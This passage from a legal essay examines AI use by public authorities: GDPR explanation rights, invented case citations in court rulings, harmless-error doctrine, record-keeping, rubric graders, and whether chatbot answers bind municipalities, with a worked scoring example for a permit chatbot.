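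In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company must explain, in a way the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. One way to do this may be to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to recourse validity, but it concerns the customer's data and not every ground for refusal. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

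Until February 2026, the United Kingdom's version of article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions, as the EU text does. The new rules generally allow these decisions but keep strict conditions for sensitive data such as health records. People also get the safeguards in article 22C, which include the rights to be told about the decision, make representations, have a person intervene and contest the decision.

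The safeguards in article 22C apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under article 22A, anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). An official who signs every draft unread is hardly meaningfully involved, so the safeguards should apply. They do not apply if the official reads the file before adopting the draft. The applicant must then rely on ordinary judicial review, but often won't know whether the official read the file.

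### The American argument for explaining the model

US federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious," or "an abuse of discretion". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars because it expected the seat belts to achieve little. The Court ruled against the government because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

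An agency that relies on a language model might therefore have to explain its choice of model, its prompts and how it validated the output. The best support comes from cases about statistical models. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association* (2007), an appeals court struck down a rule allowing truck drivers to drive 11 hours a day instead of 10. The agency had relied on a model of crash risk, but it had not disclosed the model's method in time for the public to comment or explained important parts of it.

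Suppose an agency receives 40,000 comments on a proposed rule and uses a language model to group them and summarise the objections. The agency then states that few commenters raised safety concerns. That statement depends on the language model just as the truck rule depended on the crash model. If the agency prompted the model for "the main economic objections", the summary could have left out the safety concerns. Without the prompt and a test of the model's output against a sample of comments that people had read, a court can't tell whether the agency examined the comments.

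The argument for examining how a model was used is weaker if an official used it to word a decision. Since *Morgan* (1941), unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, US courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, and they usually treat drafts and internal deliberations as outside the record. An agency can reply that its published reasons must stand on their own, and that its prompts are no more relevant than a conversation with a colleague. This reply works if the official has independently checked the facts. If the reasons rely on a finding that only the model made, the agency cannot defend that finding without explaining the model.

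### Invented authorities

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist. An invented citation in a decision is easy to prove, unlike a tool's influence on an officer's judgement. Courts in three countries have reached different conclusions about the legal effect of such citations.

In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the English High Court reviewed a decision to continue prosecuting a boy for allegedly raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. English courts can review decisions to prosecute, even though they do not determine anyone's legal position. The prosecutor's written record cited *R v J*, a supposed Court of Appeal case from 2024, three times. After the boy's lawyers discovered that the case did not exist, the prosecutor said she had meant a House of Lords case from 2009.

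*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judges, who called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but gave a "firm answer" that it did not affect the outcome. The challenge depended on whether the legal principles in the record were wrong or contrary to the prosecution service's guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticism of the others. They dismissed the challenge on 29 October 2026.

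It has not been established that AI was involved. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) says the judgment does not mention AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), The Guardian understands that an internet search returned an AI summary containing the case, while the prosecution service mentioned only an error in internet research.

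Indian courts take a much stricter view. In the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), an insolvency tribunal had relied on six authorities. Three did not exist, and the passages it quoted from the other three were not in those judgments. An appeal tribunal had repeated the list without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated and declared that a ruling based on it is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. It set both rulings aside without considering who was right about the debt.

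Two months later, the Supreme Court of India applied this to an administrative authority in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026). A customs officer had fined a man about 4.25 billion rupees for allegedly declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The judges checked the citations themselves and found that some of the cases did not exist and others did not support the conclusions the officer drew from them. They sent the case to a different officer of the same rank.

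In *Quanta Logistics*, a ruling reported in November 2026, the Bombay High Court set aside a customs order that cited two Supreme Court judgments. *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the company showed the judgments appeared in no database. The customs department could not supply copies and agreed to decide the matter afresh, so the court set the order aside by consent. The company attributed the citations to AI, but the report mentions no finding on this. The same court had gone further in October 2025, when it set aside a tax assessment. *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (ThePrint, 2025) reports that the court noted the officer's reliance on AI-generated cases and told such officers to cross-check what AI gives them.

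A Quebec court took a position in between, in a case about a private arbitration over health care facilities. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* reports that the court annulled the arbitrator's award because AI had generated significant parts of it. The articles and judgments the arbitrator relied on were all invented, and they were central to the legal analysis. The arbitrator had not made the decision that the parties had chosen them to make. The court accepted that an award might survive if the errors were peripheral. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) calls this the first Canadian ruling on AI use by a decision-maker. That description is accurate only if Chinook does not count as AI.

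| Case | What is established about AI | Effect of the invented authority |
|---|---|---|
| *LYC*, England | Nothing in the judgment | None, because the legal principles were sound |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India | Supreme Court treated the material as AI-generated | Both rulings set aside, whatever its influence |
| *Gadiya*, India | Supreme Court found apparent AI hallucinations | Penalty set aside, new officer decides |
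| *Quanta Logistics*, India | The company's allegation | Order set aside by consent |
| Arbitration, Quebec | Court found that AI wrote significant parts | Award annulled, because the inventions were central |

The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives officials a strong reason to check their citations, but it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a municipality granted the woman income support in a letter with one invented case, a literal reading would make the grant void. The English approach avoids this, but it reveals little about whether the prosecutor considered the case properly, since someone who cites a non-existent judgment cannot have read it. The Quebec test seems the most sensible for administrative decisions because it accounts for both problems. A rubric can still be stricter than the courts, since software can look up every citation before a letter goes out.

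### Defects that harmed no one

Article 6:22 of the Awb allows a court, or the authority deciding an objection, to uphold a decision despite a breach of the law if it is plausible that the breach did not disadvantage the interested parties. If the refusal cites the wrong paragraph of the right article, but the woman understood the ground and argued against it fully, annulling the refusal would only lead the authority to send the same letter with the correct paragraph number. The court can still order the authority to pay her costs.

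Other countries have comparable rules with different thresholds. English courts must refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. US courts consider whether an error was prejudicial, and the challenger usually has to show that it was. *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite procedural fairness breach* (Singh, 2026) reports a Canadian case in which the applicants had been denied a fair procedure, but the court dismissed their challenge because what they wanted to say would not have changed the decision.

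The Dutch test is about disadvantage, which can be broader than the outcome of the decision. For example, leaving the objection period out of a refusal does not make the refusal wrong, but it can cause someone to miss the chance to object.

A rubric that treats every defect alike ignores these differences. Suppose a municipality tests two drafting tools on 1,000 refusals each:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
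|---|---|---|
| Wrong paragraph number, correct ground | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong income figure | 5 | 25 |
| **Letters with a defect** | 60 | 30 |

Tool B produces half as many defective letters, but five times as many with an error that could cost someone their income. The municipality should therefore record the type of each defect separately from its probable effect, and choose between the tools mainly by probable effect.

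Training should not teach the model to ignore defects that courts would pass over. Whether a defect was harmless depends on the person and the file, so a grader that sees only the letter cannot judge it. A wrong paragraph number may not matter to an applicant with a lawyer, but it may lead someone who looks up the provision alone to conclude that she has no case. Article 6:22 also applies only after a person has objected or appealed, so it does not help anyone who gave up because the letter was confusing. Small errors can have a low weight in training. An invented authority should make the letter fail outright, since it may be harmless under *LYC* but fatal under *Gadiya*, and nobody benefits from leaving it in.

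### The record a court would need

Keeping the right documents would have shortened many of these disputes. The judges in *LYC* were dissatisfied with the explanation for *R v J*, and a saved search result could have shown where the case came from. For a decision drafted with a language model, a court would need the version record discussed under legal certainty and the log of officials' checks discussed under proper care, which together contain six items.

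| Item | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether similar applicants faced the same system |
| Prompt, including standing instructions | Whether an unpublished rule influenced the outcome |
| Inputs | Whether the model received the woman's message about the loan |
| Draft as generated | Whether an error came from the model or the official |
| Edits | What the official changed, and when |
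| Checks | Who compared which facts and citations with their sources |

Courts normally protect the confidentiality of deliberations, but the Quebec ruling suggests that invented citations or other signs of AI use may justify requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used AI and to hand over the prompts. Under *Mehrara*, by contrast, much of the record could remain undisclosed if the applicant challenged only the reasons. An authority should keep the record anyway, because it can't know when it makes the decision what the applicant will later argue.

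If a hosted model's prompts and drafts exist only on the supplier's computers, the authority might rely on the Council of State's ruling of May 2026 to argue that they are outside the case file. That argument is weak if the authority could have obtained them at any time, and under article 8:31 a court may draw its own conclusions when a party fails to produce documents it was required to produce. The contract should give the authority a copy of each log. Because the logs contain personal data, the authority also needs a date for deleting them, after the periods for objection and appeal have passed and any proceedings have ended.

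In a Dutch civil case, a company used a ChatGPT analysis to argue that a business plan was deficient. VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026) reports that the judge disregarded the analysis because the company's lawyer had not supplied the prompt or explained the temperature setting, and had used an incomplete draft of the plan. According to Barkhuysen, Zwanenburg and Hofman, in *Eerste uitspraak Afdeling Bestuursrecht over ChatGPT*, the Council of State's first ruling on the tool did not accept it as an alternative to an expert, but did not rule out its use.

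### What a high rubric score could prove

An authority might also submit the letter's score, for example to show that an automated grader found no defect. The same objections would apply unless the authority disclosed the rubric, the grader's version and settings, and the documents given to the grader. The authority would also need to show how often the grader misses real defects.

Take the grader from the earlier example, which catches 80% of defective letters and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A defective letter passes with probability 0.20 and a sound one with probability 0.95. A pass therefore changes the odds that a letter is defective as follows:

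Odds after a pass = odds before × (0.20 / 0.95) = odds before × 0.21

If the applicant's evidence has made a defect as likely as not, the prior odds are 1, and a pass from the grader lowers the probability of a defect from 50% to about 17%. This holds only if the grader is as good at catching the kind of defect in dispute as it is at catching defects in general. Suppose the applicant says that the municipality never considered her message about the loan, and the grader did not receive that message. The grader would then pass a letter with this defect as often as a sound one, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

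Even a good score adds little when the judge can look at the evidence directly. The March payslip is better proof of the woman's income than a grader's opinion of the letter, and a score can't show that the official read the file. A municipality's overall test results could be more useful if someone challenges its decision to use the tool. Results from several hundred realistic files, with errors broken down by type, could show that it met its duty of inquiry under *Tameside* by taking reasonable steps to find out whether the tool was suitable.

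A low score can be stronger evidence against the authority than a high score is in its favour. If the grader flagged the income figure and the official sent the letter unchanged, the log proves that the municipality was warned about that figure before it refused the application. The municipality would then have to show that someone looked into the warning and had a good reason to dismiss it.

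## When a chatbot answer or automatic letter binds the authority

Judicial review normally requires a decision, but much of what authorities send automatically, such as payment reminders or chatbot answers about permits, is not one. The Dutch government said in an answer published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that it knew of no authority using generative AI to take decisions. People still act on automatic messages, and someone who loses money by doing so may have no decision to enforce.

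### A letter without a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a letter produced from a computer template. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich and the accountant, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter before it was sent. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge".

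Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already waived the rest in 2014 and could not decide the same request twice.

All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that a senior colleague had to approve such a large amount, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations were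 unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted this, given how much agencies already relied on automation. Kerr would have asked whether the official acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, was handling the request and deliberately had the letter sent. Kerr considered this no different from dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake and signing it unread.

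Kerr's view is the better one for letters that a language model writes. Under the majority's test, a letter binds the authority if an official reads the draft and agrees with it, but may not if the official sends it unread, so an authority could avoid being bound by being careless. Recipients cannot protect themselves against this because they see only the letter. Under Kerr's approach, some mistakes could still have been corrected, because Australian law sometimes lets an authority replace a legally invalid decision, but the tax office chose not to argue this.

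The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). No court ruled on whether the office had to do what it had said it would do even without a decision. Pintarich's lawyers tried to add claims in contract and estoppel (a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on) only after the appeal judges asked about them, and the judges held that it was too late.

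A chatbot's answer fails the majority's test more clearly than Pintarich's letter did, because no official considers the case. It might also fail Kerr's test, since few people would mistake a chat message for a permit. Someone who relied on the answer therefore usually has to argue that it created a legitimate expectation.

### Three legal systems

Dutch courts ask first whether there was a promise, then whether it counts as a promise by the competent authority, and finally whether the authority has to keep it. The Council of State (Raad van State) introduced these steps in May 2019 in a case about a roof extension in Amsterdam. That September, it applied them to a family who had put a caravan on a site without a permit. The family said that an alderman had promised not to enforce the rules, but they lost at the first step because they offered nothing to support this.

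Van de Sande (2019), in *Het vertrouwensbeginsel en schadevergoeding*, explains what each step involves:

- **Promise:** A statement counts if it reasonably gives someone the impression that the authority has taken a deliberate position on how it will use a power in their case. General information does not count. The claim also fails if the person misstated the facts or should have realised that the statement conflicted with the rules.
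- **Attribution:** The person must have had good reason to think that the speaker was expressing the authority's view. A building inspector or someone in the permit department can make such a promise without having the power to decide. A counter clerk whose job is to give general information cannot.
- **Other interests:** The promise weighs heavily, but a statute, the public interest or the interests of third parties can outweigh it. The authority may then have to compensate the person for losses that they would not have suffered without the expectation.

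The Association of Dutch Municipalities (VNG) concludes in *Het vertrouwensbeginsel in het privaatrecht* (2022) that officials' promises now bind authorities more readily than before. The Dutch Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, adopted the same steps in December 2021.

English courts hold an authority to a statement only if the statement is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as Lord Justice Bingham put it in *MFK Underwriting*, a tax case from 1990. Someone who wants to rely on an informal answer must also have disclosed all the relevant facts and made clear that they wanted a considered answer. If these conditions are met, the authority needs a sufficient public interest to go back on its statement. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority could not close the home it had promised a severely disabled woman for life. Planning law is stricter. In *Reprotech* (2002),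 a company relied on a planning officer's view that it needed no planning permission to generate electricity at a waste plant. The House of Lords held that the officer's view did not bind the council, because a statute provides a formal procedure for settling the question and planning decisions also affect the public.

US federal law gives the least protection, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) shows. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. Before taking overtime as a school bus driver, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described a rule that Congress had repealed four years earlier and gave him an outdated official form with the same mistake. Richmond worked the extra hours and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

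The Court ruled against Richmond because the Constitution allows payments from the federal treasury only if a statute authorises them. It left open whether estoppel could succeed against the government in other kinds of cases, but noted that it had reversed every lower court decision it had reviewed that allowed such a claim. It also feared that liability would lead the government to restrict the free information it gives the public. That concern is reasonable, but the rule left Richmond to bear the loss from a mistake he had tried to avoid by asking.

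### A shed on a corner plot

Suppose a resident asks a municipal chatbot whether she needs a permit for a garden shed. It tells her that she does not, and she spends €6,000 building one. The rules exempt sheds in back gardens, but not sheds beside a public road. Her house is on a corner, and the shed stands next to the side street. A neighbour complains, and the municipality orders her to remove it.

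A resident's legal position depends on what she asked the chatbot. She may have typed only "Do I need a permit for a shed?" Or she may have given her address and uploaded a drawing, and the chatbot replied, "You do not need a permit for this shed at this address."

| | General question | Address and drawing supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch step 1: promise | No, general information | Probably |
| Dutch step 2: attribution | Not reached | Uncertain |
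| Dutch step 3: other interests | Not reached | Depends mainly on the harm to the neighbour |
| England | Not bound, because a decisive fact was missing | Probably not bound, because of *Reprotech* |
| United States | Not bound | Very probably not bound |

*Richmond* concerned federal money, and a municipal permit falls under state law, so the case does not settle the question in American law. A closer federal precedent is *Utah Power* (1917), which the Court cites in *Richmond*. A company had relied on what officials told it and built power plants and lines in a public forest. The Court held that officials could not bind the government to allow what the law prohibited. State courts make exceptions for permits, but usually only in unusual circumstances.

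The second Dutch step is the hardest to predict. The municipality could compare the chatbot to a counter clerk. The resident could reply that a clerk would have sent her to the permit department, whereas this chatbot examined her drawing and gave a verdict. Her argument seems stronger, because the second step depends on what she could reasonably assume, and the municipality designed the tool that led to her assumption. But if the chatbot had only repeated the website's general text, the comparison with a clerk would be convincing.

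At the third step, the municipality would have to show more than a general interest in enforcing its rules. According to Van de Sande, that general interest need not be decisive if nobody can point to a significant, specific interest at risk. A shed that blocks drivers' view of the junction would probably have to go, but one that only annoys the neighbour might stay.

In the first version, the resident did not mention the side street because she did not know it mattered. Dutch and English law both put much of the risk of missing facts on the person asking. This is harsh when the chatbot has the rules and she does not, and one question from the chatbot would have avoided the problem.

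**Disclaimers.** The Dutch government's online permit check carries a warning that users cannot derive any rights from the outcome, which depends on their own answers. Aan de slag met de Omgevingswet's *Wegwijzer veelgestelde vragen Omgevingsloket* adds that users must still apply if their municipality later tells them they need a permit. Under the Dutch test, a court can usually disregard a general disclaimer, and only a sufficiently specific reservation prevents a statement from counting as a promise. "No rights can be derived from this chat" would therefore protect the municipality less than "This does not apply if your shed is beside a road." In England, even a general warning next to the answer could count as a relevant qualification.

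**Reliance.** Dutch compensation covers only the losses that the expectation caused. If the resident had finished the shed before she asked, she would get nothing. If she can move it behind the house for €1,500, her loss is closer to €1,500 than to €6,000. She also has to prove what the chatbot told her, just as the caravan owners had to prove what their alderman had told them. The chatbot may answer differently if she asks again, so the municipality should let users save the conversation.

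### Rulings so far

No court appears to have decided by late 2026 whether a public authority is bound by its chatbot's answer. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about authorities and usually make recommendations, have only started to examine the subject. In August, the Danish Ombudsman announced in *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026) that he was asking selected municipalities about chatbots and voicebots that deal directly with citizens. He has not yet made a finding. England's ombudsman for local government, LGSCO, runs its own chatbot, which finds and summarises information already on the LGSCO website.

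An older type of complaint may be a better guide to what an ombudsman would do. Ombudsman Western Australia describes an authority whose FAQ page was less detailed than a separate document on the same subject. Someone who had read only the FAQ page received a higher bill than expected. The authority apologised but did not change the bill. After the Ombudsman investigated, the authority corrected the page, reviewed the case and reduced the charges. The person got a remedy without having to show that the page contained a promise.

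The best-known chatbot ruling, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), is a private law case. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. A Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay, and rejected what the tribunal saw as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

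A municipality could hardly use that argument either, but the rest of the case applies less well to municipalities. An airline can give a customer a discount at its own expense. If a municipality lets the shed stay, the neighbour bears part of the burden, and sometimes a statute forbids the municipality from allowing it. *Moffatt* therefore supports compensating the resident more clearly than it supports letting her keep the shed.

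### When simple guidance departs from the law

A chatbot can mislead people even if it works as its designers intended. In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) report on research from 2019 to 2023 into the automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law. One of these tools was Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, which simplified technical information.

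Blank and Osofsky call the underlying problem "simplexity", where the government explains the law in clear and simple terms without showing its complexity or formally simplifying it. For example, "You don't need a permit for a shed" is true for most residents but omits the exception for corner plots, which remains in force. They see a trade-off between representing the law accurately and making it accessible, so better technology will not remove the problem entirely.

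UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that automated government guidance is often helpful but sometimes incorrect. A leaflet can also be wrong, but its reader can see that it was written for everyone. Because a chatbot answers the resident's own question, she can more easily believe that the answer takes her circumstances into account. The recommendations to agencies in Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies* (2023) include measures on transparency, reliance and disclaimers.

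Language models have added a tendency to answer even when they lack the necessary information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on a 2026 test in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers with official government sources. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated that they lacked information, and tried to answer every question even when the result was incomplete or wrong.

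### Criteria for a permit chatbot

The legal tests and this research suggest three main criteria. The chatbot should state the conditions on which its answer depends, ask for any decisive fact that the user has left out, and make clear whether it is giving information or a commitment. Here are three possible answers to the question about the shed:

- **Short:** "No, you don't need a permit for a garden shed."
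- **Cautious:** "The rules depend on your situation. No rights can be derived from this chat. Please contact the municipality."
- **Conditional:** "Usually not, if the shed is behind your house and not beside a public road. Is your house on a corner? This is general information. The permit department can confirm in writing whether your plan needs a permit."

| Criterion | Short | Cautious | Conditional |
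|---|---|---|---|
| States the conditions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for the decisive fact | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separates information from commitment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helps the user decide what to do | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dutch courts also take specific reservations like the condition about the road seriously, so in this case a helpful answer protects the municipality.

A conflict remains when the chatbot is still unsure after asking. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct definite answer, 0 for referring the user to an official, and deducts λ points for a wrong definite answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p), so the chatbot should answer only if:

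p > λ / (1 + λ)

The chatbot's confidence must be above 80% when λ is 4 and above 95% when λ is 19. The table shows how three chatbots might score on 1,000 questions.

| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | Referred | Average score, λ = 4 | Average score, λ = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone at once | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Refers everyone | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Asks first, then answers or refers | 840 | 10 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

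If the developer sets a high penalty and never trains the model to ask questions, the safest strategy is to refer everyone to an official, which avoids wrong answers but makes the chatbot useless. Asking questions first works much better, although 150 people still have to contact an official and some will give up before they do.

The two kinds of wrong answer also need different penalties. Someone wrongly told that she needs no permit may have to demolish a shed, while someone wrongly told that she needs one loses time and perhaps a fee, or drops a lawful plan. The second mistake does less harm but is easier to overlook, because people who drop their plans are unlikely to complain.

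Dutch law gives municipalities a reason to prefer the cautious answer, since an answer about a specific address is more likely to count as a promise. But this caution could cost more than it saves. If the ten wrong answers in the last row each led to a loss of €1,500, full compensation would cost €15,000. If an official's time costs €20 per enquiry, having officials answer the 840 questions that the chatbot got right would cost €16,800. On these figures, the municipality could pay for every mistake and still save €1,800 by letting the chatbot answer.
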